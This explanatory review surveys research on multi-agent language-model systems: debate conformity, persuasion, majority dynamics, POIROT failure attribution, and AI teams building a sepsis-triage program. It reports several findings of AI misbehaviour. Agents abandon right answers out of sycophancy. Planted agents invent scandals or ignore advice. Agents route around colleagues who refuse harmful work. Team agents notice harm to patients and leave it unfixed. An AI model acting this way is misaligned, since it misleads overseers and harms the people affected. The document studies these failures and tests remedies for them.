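| Only after reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Without the control, conformity would have looked much more common. The copies changed their answers in 2,436 cases after seeing those of their peers, but in more than half of these cases they also changed their answers when alone.

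Even 960 may be too many, since a single run without peers doesn't prove that a copy would always keep its answer. In 581 cases, a copy changed its answer when alone but kept it after seeing its peers' answers. Some of these copies may have kept their answers because peers agreed with them, but the number also suggests that many answers vary by chance from run to run. A chance change would often match a peer's answer, because the peers are copies of the same model.

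How often a model changes its answer without seeing a peer's message depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A raw count of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of how easily peers sway a model.

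When the copies conformed, they corrected more answers than they spoiled, mainly because more of them had started out wrong. After seeing their peers' answers, they abandoned 20.1% of the 1,466 right answers they had kept on reconsideration and corrected 19.3% of the 1,811 wrong ones. By the break-even condition for challenges, conformity at these rates raises accuracy only if fewer than about 49% of the answers start out right. Here 45% did, so accuracy rose slightly.

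A copy can adopt a right answer only if a peer offers one, and no peer did in 891 of those 1,811 wrong cases. When Hao and colleagues compared cases with similar peer support for the first answer, copies moved to an available right answer 33% of the time and away from a right answer 24% of the time. So the copies could sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones, but the number of peers on each side mattered far more. In a further test, the researchers chose the answers of four peers. Accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

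On the disputed questions, the copies' average accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when they reconsidered alone and to 45.9% when they read their peers' reasoning. Reconsidering alone therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether or not the copies had read their peers' reasoning. This resembles the ties in the comparisons at equal cost.

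### What makes a message persuasive

Unlike the agents in the urn model, real agents also respond to the reasons that peers give. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much by splitting peers' messages into parts. They used three small open models, each debating with copies of itself, and read the probabilities that an agent gave to its own earlier answer and to the answer of a peer that disagreed:

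preference for the peer's answer = log (probability of the peer's answer / probability of the agent's own)

For Qwen3.5-9B, the peers' answers alone raised this preference by 0.59, multiplying the odds in favour of the peer's answer by about 1.8. Their reasoning, with the final-answer line removed, raised it by 1.31, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. The reasoning therefore accounted for 69% of the influence (1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31)), compared with 60% for Gemma-4-E4B. These shares probably overstate the effect of the arguments themselves, because an agent can often infer the answer from the reasoning even without the last line.

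Agents often settled on a new answer as soon as they read a peer's message, before writing anything. For cases in which an agent changed its answer, Batra and colleagues made it choose an option immediately after reading its peers' messages. Qwen3.5-9B's choice already matched its eventual new answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 22.3% when it had changed its answer without peers. The gap was also large for Gemma (48.5% against 12.6%) and smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% against 35.4%). An agent's explanation for changing its answer may therefore be partly a justification written afterwards, which makes it weak evidence that the agent checked the peer's argument.

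Reasoning can be persuasive without being sound. In the table from Hao and colleagues' debates, the copies that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. The researchers also tested what a single peer could add to a wrong answer to make it more convincing. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

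| What the peer sent | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a statement that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models gave way most often when the peer's message included plausible wrong reasoning. Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to give way but DeepSeek less likely, so some models seem better than others at detecting a missing argument. Hao and colleagues picked these 500 cases because GPT-4o had seemed prone to being misled on them, so the rates exaggerate the danger in an ordinary debate and the comparison is unfair to GPT-4o.

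#### Who seems to have written it

A model gives the same text more weight if it takes the text for its own. Batra and colleagues showed an agent its previous response and a peer's response with the labels swapped and the text unchanged. Labelling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds in favour of that response's answer by about 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving a response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. In a debate, this preference gives an agent some protection against its peers' influence, but it would also make the agent slower to give up its own mistakes.

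The agents also responded to descriptions of the peer. In all three models, describing the peer's record on similar questions as strong rather than poor had more effect than calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public. A peer described as a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than one with no description. Giving more weight to record than to status is sensible, but the agents could not check whether the descriptions were true.

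A meaningless group label can change how often a model adopts its peers' answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers who unanimously gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models switched to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. The rate was 16.4% when the model and its peers were assigned to a "blue" group, and 4.2% when the peers were assigned to a "green" group instead. The peers were equally wrong in every case, so the models' resistance to the green group had nothing to do with the question. The models would presumably have discounted a correct green majority too, but the experiment did not test this.

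### Tone and settled opinions

A debate can sound much more heated without changing what the models conclude. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 survey questions about politics and society. Before each reply, the model received an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to stress-test the other's position, or one that left the tone open. After replying, it reported how much it agreed with the message it had just answered and which option it now chose.

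Depending on the group, the models reported strong agreement with the peer's message in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but in only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these reports mostly reached the same conclusion, so the difference was visible in the text. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's last choice matched its first.

Qian also privately told one model to oppose whatever its partner said. The partner then expressed disagreement in about three-quarters of its replies, up from about a quarter. But it changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the forced opposition. The argument did lead one model, Qwen3.8-27B, to lower its rating of its own earlier reasoning from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, though it still chose the same option.

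These results don't necessarily contradict the conformity that Hao and colleagues found, because the two studies count different things. Hao and colleagues followed up only the questions on which the copies disagreed. If copies in full agreement would have kept their answers, only 10% of all first answers (2,436 of 24,500) would have changed after the copies saw their peers' answers. Qian counted every debate, and in most of them the models seem to have agreed from the start. Even with no instruction about tone, the models reported strong agreement with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered.

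The kind of question probably matters as well. An argument can expose a mistake in a calculation, but a survey question about values has no right answer, so Qian's models were not resisting errors or missing corrections when they kept their opinions. Changes were rare and concentrated in cases where a model strongly agreed with a peer that had just objected to its position. In those cases, the model switched 55% to 100% of the time, though each percentage is based on 20 cases or fewer.

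Newer models still follow their peers when they have no firm preference. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models filled a gap in a sentence where several words would fit, such as one about a plain-looking soup that turns out to be surprisingly good. Each model chose between the same words 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all chosen the word it favoured less. Repeating each question separates the peers' effect from chance variation.

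When participants chose a word the model itself often wrote, one participant raised that word's share of the model's choices by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word with a largely different meaning. When participants chose one of the model's own words, Claude Opus 5.5 was the least affected (33 points) and Gemini 3.8 Flash the most (73).

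The result covers only ten sentences, and none of the plausible words was wrong. It does suggest that conformity is most dangerous when a strong model is unsure, which is also when a developer would most want a second opinion. Peers may well push the model towards a plausible error then, but they are unlikely to persuade it of something absurd.

### When models give up right answers

Debates among older models often made the final vote less accurate. Wynn and colleagues tested ten teams of three agents on three sets of questions. On commonsense questions, all ten teams scored 0.8 to 8 percentage points lower after debating than in a vote on their first answers. Seven teams also lost accuracy on general knowledge, but six gained on school mathematics, where a reader can check the steps. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

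An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. This is consistent with conformity, but Wynn and colleagues did not test agents reconsidering alone, so some agents may have abandoned correct answers for reasons unrelated to their peers. An agent may also be less sure from the start of an answer that no other agent gives.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, describe the problem as sycophancy between models, in which an agent puts agreement ahead of its task. They took debates in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, and counted how often the agents failed to end in agreement on the right answer. With two debaters and no judge, this happened in 80% to 86% of debates on commonsense questions and 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro. Teams of three failed less often. The figures overstate how often agents abandoned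 right answers, because they include debates in which the right agent kept its answer and the other never accepted it.

Agents that gave up right answers more often also had higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.90. GPT-5-mini assigned these scores by reading the debate and looking for agents that changed their answers to match others without reasoning independently. An agent that often changes its answer tends to score high on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that sycophancy caused the errors.

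Mistaken challenges can also sway models outside a debate. In a University of Arizona study, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, researchers held long conversations with seven models released by early 2025. The false statements and arguments came from prompts, not peer models. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm repeated false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which fits the finding that conformity depends on uncertainty. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement in one conversation, so a single reply might not predict the next. However, four of the seven corrected all their errors when given a second chance.

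*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) shows that one persuasive but dishonest agent can lead a group towards a wrong answer.

### Conformity in large groups

Researchers can isolate the influence of a majority by asking a question with no right answer. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. It then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026, although its models date from 2024 or earlier.

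For nine of the ten models shown, the chance of choosing an option followed the same curve:

chance = ½ × (tanh(βm) + 1)

Here m is the option's lead as a share of the group, tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 50 agents split 30 to 20, m is 0.2, and an agent that copied a random peer would join the majority 60% of the time. With a β of 2, an agent joins it 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With a β of 0.5, it joins only 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. The majority tends to grow when β is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. To reach full agreement quickly, a group needs a higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of its size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

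For most of the models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, so each had a maximum group size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to how well agents read the list of opinions. In its measurements, agents always followed a three-to-one majority, however long the list, but became worse at detecting a narrow majority as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major differences when they asked the models simply to count, so the cause of the limit remains uncertain.

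Agreement on a meaningless choice is harmless and sometimes useful. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment had no correct answer, no reward and no information that only some agents had. It therefore can't show whether agents would resist a mistaken majority.

A follow-up gave the agents a reason to resist. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on many of which a model had a leaning of its own. They added this leaning, h, to the formula:

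chance = ½ × (tanh(β(m + h)) + 1)

If h is 0.2 in favour of one opinion, an agent is still more likely than not to choose the other once the opposing majority's lead exceeds 20% of the group. If the majority force is strong enough, a group that starts with such a majority can keep it, even though every member would favour the other side in a balanced group. The researchers calculated that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. Simulations that started from the disfavoured opinion largely confirmed which pairs could leave a group stuck. A strong leaning could overcome the majority. For example, Gemma agents always returned to preferring renewable energy over fossil fuels.

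Batra and colleagues found a similar effect in small teams answering questions with known answers. When three agents began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that reconsidered alone. For two of the three models, a majority vote after debate was still about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers, and there was no clear difference for the third.

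The loss of independence was much larger. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where they had first disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters by the formula for effective opinions, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. Agreement after a long debate is therefore hardly better evidence than one agent's answer.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

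Telling agents to aim for correct answers doesn't seem to stop them from abandoning those answers. Wynn and colleagues told agents that each correct answer would earn a payoff and that they should maximise their total. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many teams more often.

Yao and colleagues instead gave each agent one of eight personas, ranging from a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony to a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees. Teams of peacemakers generally did worst, and many of the best teams combined the two types. But the gains were small. In debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on commonsense questions, the best of 81 combinations raised accuracy from 81.0% to 82.1%, still below the 85.5% that Qwen scored alone. Even that gain is exaggerated, because the best combination was chosen using the same questions that were used to measure the gain.

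Adding a judge worked better. When Qwen3-32B chose between two debaters' answers, accuracy rose by about 1.5 to 6.5 points, compared with under two points in teams of three. Part of the larger gain may come from breaking ties, since two debaters who disagree have no majority. When the debaters disagreed and one was right, the judge still chose the wrong answer in 36% to 46% of cases, against 50% expected from random choice.

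A single dissenter can make people less likely to conform to a majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines, and one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found no such effect in language models when the ally and the majority belonged to the same group. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other group, the ally raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. An ally reduced conformity only when it shared the model's group and the majority did not, and in that case conformity was already low, falling from 7.6% to 5.2%.

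Having the models reason step by step before answering was more effective, cutting conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removing most of the effect of group labels. Reasoning also made the models better at the questions, which left them less uncertain and so probably less open to influence. But the majority of peers was wrong every time, so a model that ignored its peers would have scored perfectly. The result therefore can't show whether reasoning also makes models less willing to accept a valid correction.

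Hao and colleagues tested that trade-off with an instruction that encouraged agents to think independently. They first used the answer key to find agents that had the right answer and kept it when working alone, then gave the instruction to the one-fifth of them that seemed most at risk. These agents adopted wrong answers from their peers 13.6 percentage points less often, and their accuracy rose by 14.6 points. However, all of them had started with the right answer, so messages from their peers could not have improved their answers.

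The benefit disappeared when the researchers, without using the key, gave the instruction to the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points, and accuracy showed no clear change. Information available before the exchange predicted fairly well which agents would follow a peer (AUROC 0.80), but predicted much less well which would abandon a right answer (0.66).

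Training may teach a model to make that distinction. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, test models with both misleading arguments and valid corrections, so a model can't do well by never changing its answer. Their training method, Holistic DPO, balances examples of both kinds (A*STAR, *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion*, 2026). The arguments in these tests come from users, so a developer would still need to check whether the training also works for messages from other models.

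## Tests inside working teams of agents

In most of the experiments so far, every agent read the same exam question. Agents in a working team do different jobs and see different parts of the record, so each may know something about a mistake that the others don't. Two papers from 2026 tested whether such agents can find one another's faults. In one, the agents questioned each other after their team had failed, and in the other they reviewed each other's code while building a program.

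### How POIROT works

When a team of agents makes a bad trade or picks the wrong treatment, its developer has to find out which part of the system caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, published Who&When, a collection for testing ways to do this. It contains failure records from 127 systems, with notes that identify the agent responsible. The simplest method is to give the whole record to one outside model and ask which agent was at fault. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, ask the agents that did the work instead.

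A model first lists every component that could have caused the failure, including agents, software, equipment and people. In the self-assessment phase, each agent rereads the messages it sent and received, then writes a report on itself and on any colleague whose behaviour contradicted the evidence. Every agent then reads a summary of all the reports, which ends with a list of the agents that more than one colleague suspected. In the interrogation phase, the agents take turns questioning any colleague they choose. Finally, each agent votes in private for one component, several or none, and the component with the most support becomes the team's answer.

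The researchers ran an ablation to measure what each phase contributed. In the first condition, agents voted after reading only their part of the record. In the second, they wrote their own reports before voting. In the third, they also read everyone else's reports, and in the fourth, they questioned each other as well. The baseline was a single outside model that read the whole record and answered once.

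The researchers used three sets of failures. The first was 121 cases from Who&When, with two to four agents each. The second came from RehabTeam, in which three agents plan walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy who use a robotic exoskeleton. Across 150 runs, the researchers planted faults in the agents, a sensor and a parent's behaviour, alone or in combination. The third came from TradingAgents, in which 12 agents decide how to trade a company's shares. Each of its 102 runs contained one of six faults, such as a news analyst that invents a scandal. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

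The table shows how often each method identified the fault correctly, in percent.

| Test set and model | Single evaluator | Record only | Own report | Shared reports | Interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who&When** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 53.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 50.4 |
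| **RehabTeam** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3 | 32.0 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 29.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 18.7 |
| **TradingAgents** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2 | 37.3 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 50.0 |

The full protocol, which includes interrogation, beat the single evaluator in eight of the nine rows, but only five of those leads were statistically significant. The version that stopped after each agent's own report beat the evaluator in all nine, eight of them significantly. The full protocol was never significantly better than this shorter version and was significantly worse in four rows.

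On average, writing a report raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, sharing the reports lowered it by 12.9, and interrogation raised it by 0.4. Nearly all the loss from sharing came from TradingAgents, and the other two test sets lost less than one point on average. Interrogation raised accuracy by an average of 13 points on TradingAgents but lowered it by 15 on RehabTeam. On Who&When, where the records are short, no phase had a clear effect.

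### Why separate reports helped

Writing a report made agents more selective. When GPT-OSS 20B voted on the trading failures from the record alone, each agent blamed an average of 7.6 of the 15 components. After writing a report, 55% of the agents blamed none and 41% blamed exactly one. Nearly all the votes that blamed a component were right, and the team's accuracy rose from 37% to 67%. Abstentions do no harm in this kind of vote, so a few well-informed agents can decide the result. The instructions probably helped too, because they told agents that finding nothing wrong was a valid answer.

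The team did much better than any of its members, but the comparison is uneven. An agent's vote counted as right only if it named the culprit and nothing else, whereas on the trading failures the team only had to give the culprit more support than any other component.

The comparison with the single evaluator is also uneven. On RehabTeam and TradingAgents, the version that stops after the agents' own reports used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the evaluator. With the same number of tokens, a developer could have run the evaluator many times and taken a vote, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not test. A vote would probably not have helped GPT-OSS 120B on the trading failures, because the model gave nearly the same answer in all 17 runs of each fault, and for four of the six faults that answer was always wrong. A vote might have helped in other rows, where the evaluator's answers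 varied more.

A better evaluator might also narrow the gap. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method, run with Opus 5, named the right agent in 71.2% of cases on one part of Who&When. The best result in the table for that collection is 59.5%. The figures show that the single evaluator in the POIROT experiments was a fairly weak baseline, but they don't show which approach is better, because the models and the exact cases differ.

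### How a harmless oddity drew the votes

In the trading records, a data feed gives financial results from the future. The researchers had not planted this anomaly as a fault, and it did not cause the bad trades, but most agents mentioned it in their reports.

In one set of runs, the real fault was a risk manager that ignored its colleagues' advice to reduce risk. When DeepSeek's agents voted after writing their own reports, the team correctly blamed the risk manager in all 17 runs. After the agents had read each other's reports, it did so in only one run. In nearly all the others, it blamed the fundamentals analyst, the agent that studies the company's accounts. Across all six faults, accuracy fell by 49 points for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B.

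The agents mostly kept their original suspect and added another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven of the 12 agents suspect the risk manager and the other five suspect nobody, so the team correctly identifies the risk manager by seven votes to none. After reading the reports, all 12 name the fundamentals analyst, and the original seven still name the risk manager too. The team now wrongly blames the fundamentals analyst by 12 votes to seven.

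This differs from an informational cascade, in which people abandon their own evidence to follow others. It is also harder to notice than the conformity seen in question answering, because each vote still contains the agent's own judgement. After GPT-OSS 120B agents read the shared reports, 48% of their votes newly included the component at fault, but 82% of the votes also gained a component that was not at fault.

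Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the fundamentals analyst, but the results for individual faults show that GPT-OSS 120B's teams usually blamed the market analyst instead. How the count handles ties may explain part of this. After sharing, all 12 of DeepSeek's agents cast identical votes in 55% of cases, and its agents named two components on average. When every agent names the same two components, they tie. The market analyst and the fundamentals analyst come first and second in the list of components, and the collapse largely did not affect faults in these two agents, as would be expected if ties went to the component listed first. In that case, the counting method caused some of the 49-point drop, and a developer who saw both names would have had the faulty component among them.

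The researchers suggest three remedies but tested none of them. Agents could be limited to naming one root cause, the summary could omit the list of shared suspects, or a vote could count for less the more components it names. The last remedy would not break the tie when all the votes are identical. Repeating the test with a clean data feed would show how much of the loss depended on this one anomaly.

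### What interrogation changed

Questioning reduced the agreement that sharing reports had created. In DeepSeek's trading teams, unanimous cases fell from 55% to 1%, and accuracy recovered from 36.3% to 66.7%, still well below the 85.3% that the same agents had achieved before they read each other's reports.

The individual votes got worse even as the team's accuracy rose. DeepSeek's agents went from naming two components on average to naming three, because they picked up more suspicions from the agents they questioned, and the share of votes that named only the culprit fell from 9% to 3%. Those added suspicions were spread over several components, so the fundamentals analyst no longer dominated the count and the real culprit often got the most votes. The votes were more varied but had not become independent again, since an agent can't remove the influence of what other agents have told it.

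In RehabTeam, no harmless anomaly had drawn the agents' votes to one component, so interrogation had little to correct. It mostly led agents to accuse more components, and accuracy fell by 13 to 16 points for all three models. For example, when the doctor and the physiotherapist were both at fault, DeepSeek's team was right in nine of ten runs after sharing reports but in only two of ten after interrogation.

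This result is discouraging for peer questioning because the conditions seemed favourable. Each agent had seen a different part of the record, so a good question could have brought out evidence the questioner lacked. But the agents always read the summary of reports before questioning anyone, so the ablation measures what interrogation adds once agents know whom their colleagues suspect. It can't show whether agents would do better if they asked their questions first.

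Interrogation also used by far the most tokens of any phase. For each trading failure, DeepSeek used about 40,000 tokens as a single evaluator, 583,000 when the agents voted after their own reports, and 3.3 million with interrogation. For each question, the system had to send the answering agent its whole record again.

### How the conclusion was reversed

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the full protocol did better than the single evaluator and individual agents, and credited this to peer interrogation and to a formula that gives slightly more weight to the votes of agents that blame themselves.

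The revised version of November 2026 added the ablation and replaced two of the four original models with a newer one. It concludes that the benefit comes from independent reports and private votes. Replacing the formula with equal weights changed no answers. The revised version also found no tendency for the protocol's advantage to grow with case difficulty, which the first version had reported.

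The size of the advantage also changed, from an early gain of 2.8 points over the single evaluator, listed in the code repository for *POIROT*, to 13.2 points in the revised paper. Both figures are for GPT-OSS 120B on Who&When. Many papers describe systems that combine several steps and report only that the whole system beats a single model. *POIROT* illustrates why such a result doesn't show that the gain came from agents talking to each other.

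### Why teams can act less safely than one agent

POIROT looks for a fault after a failure, but developers would rather have agents catch problems while they work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had found that agents often fail to do this, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Teams of agents served business goals better than a single agent running on the same model, but they scored lower on ethics. In simulated consulting firms, when some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal, their colleagues stopped emailing them and continued the work.

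In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tested remedies. In their main task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents are told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program can do both, so the agents have to decide which goal matters more.

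In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In another, a project manager divided the job among eight coders, who could not message each other. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs. The table shows how many percentage points each other arrangement gained over the plain team.

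| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| All five | 24.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 |

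The safety lead was a coder that the manager made responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work and shared with every coder. Using both was the most reliable remedy.

The remedies mainly changed how the teams weighed patients' lives against the budget. For four of the five models, the combined remedy made the team more cautious than a single agent. A higher rate does not mean that the program was better at recognising sepsis, because a program that treated everyone would catch every case, at enormous cost.

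#### Why mutual critique didn't reliably help

The researchers tried three kinds of review: each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everyone. A coder could not finish its part until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably brought teams back to the behaviour of a single agent.

One likely reason is that each review covered only one part of the program. A part can work as instructed while the complete program sends sick patients home, and a reviewer may see this only by running the complete program on real data. But telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably fix this, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. Giving that responsibility to one named agent worked better.

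Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but left it to a colleague, argued that it didn't need fixing or ignored it.

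The researchers then compared single agents and teams after adjusting for these three behaviours. The average gap shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9, which suggests that most of it arose because nobody checked or acted. The safety lead's advantage over the plain team also shrank, from 26.4 points to 6.4. The document's advantage fell only from 15.2 points to 14.4, so the document seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more.

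This analysis doesn't prove that the missing checks caused the gap, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. Sonnet 4.6 also had each program's results when it read the record, which may have influenced what it noted, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. The analysis left out the teams with reviewers, so it can't show whether the reviewers missed the harm or found it and let it pass.

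#### Weaker effects on other tasks

In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, and false stories drew the most readers. Single agents' programs scored 12.4 points higher on avoiding misinformation than plain teams' programs. The safety lead alone closed 1.5 points of this gap, the document alone closed 5.3, and the two together closed 8.5. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing still left a gap of 10.4 points. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains much less of the gap here than in the sepsis task, perhaps because agents in plain teams noticed the harm in only 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task.

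More capable models did not consistently have larger or smaller gaps. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five on sepsis and the smallest on news, at about three points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how the same model behaves alone, or from how a team of its copies behaves on another task.

The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with something harmful, such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' score above the single agent's, and also adding a safety document raised it further. Most of the other models had a smaller initial gap between teams and single agents.

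### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, having more agents comment on the work was not enough. POIROT's agents identified faults best when each formed its own judgement before hearing the others, and the software teams acted most safely when one agent was accountable for the whole result. Communication sometimes helped, as when the group chat made Mythos Preview's sepsis teams much safer. But POIROT's agents were too strongly influenced by their colleagues, while the agents in the software teams did too little about their colleagues' work, so a remedy for one problem could make the other worse.

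POIROT did better by replacing a single evaluator with many separate judges, while the software teams did better after one agent, the safety lead, took charge. The results probably differ because of what the central agent could do. POIROT's single evaluator could only read a long record, whereas the safety lead could gather new evidence by running the program and seeing which patients it missed, and could then change the code.

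Neither study tested teams of different models, whose errors might have been less similar. Every case in the POIROT experiments contained a failure, and the agents knew this, so the results don't show how often they would accuse a colleague when nothing had gone wrong. The software tasks all forced a choice between safety and a business goal, so they don't show whether mutual review helps with more ordinary work without that choice, such as checking code for bugs or a calculation for mistakes.

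## AI reviewers at work on real papers and code

Researchers and companies use language models to review scientific papers and computer code. Nobody has a full list of the errors in such work, so researchers have to evaluate the models without one. Some compare a model's review of a paper with human reviews, and others plant errors in the paper so they know what the model should find. Companies that use AI to review code mostly measure how programmers respond to its comments.

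### A panel of eight models

When researchers submit a paper to a machine-learning conference, several reviewers score it separately and list its weaknesses. The authors answer in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called the area chair weighs the arguments and recommends a decision. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had a panel of up to eight language models, each from a different family, go through these four stages for 1,404 submissions to six conferences from 2021 to 2025. They then compared the results with the human record.

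A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But eight models together did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. All eight models' reviews combined still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers named.

The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors, which can explain why eight models were worth so few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every reviewer is equally accurate and that errors have a correlation of 0.15 among humans and 0.4 among models. By the formula for averaging correlated scores, eight models leave (1 + 7 × 0.4) / 8, or 47.5%, of a single reviewer's error variance, the same as about 2.6 humans. Adding more such models could never make the panel worth more than 3.4 humans, because the remaining variance can't fall below 40%.

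When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). The shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

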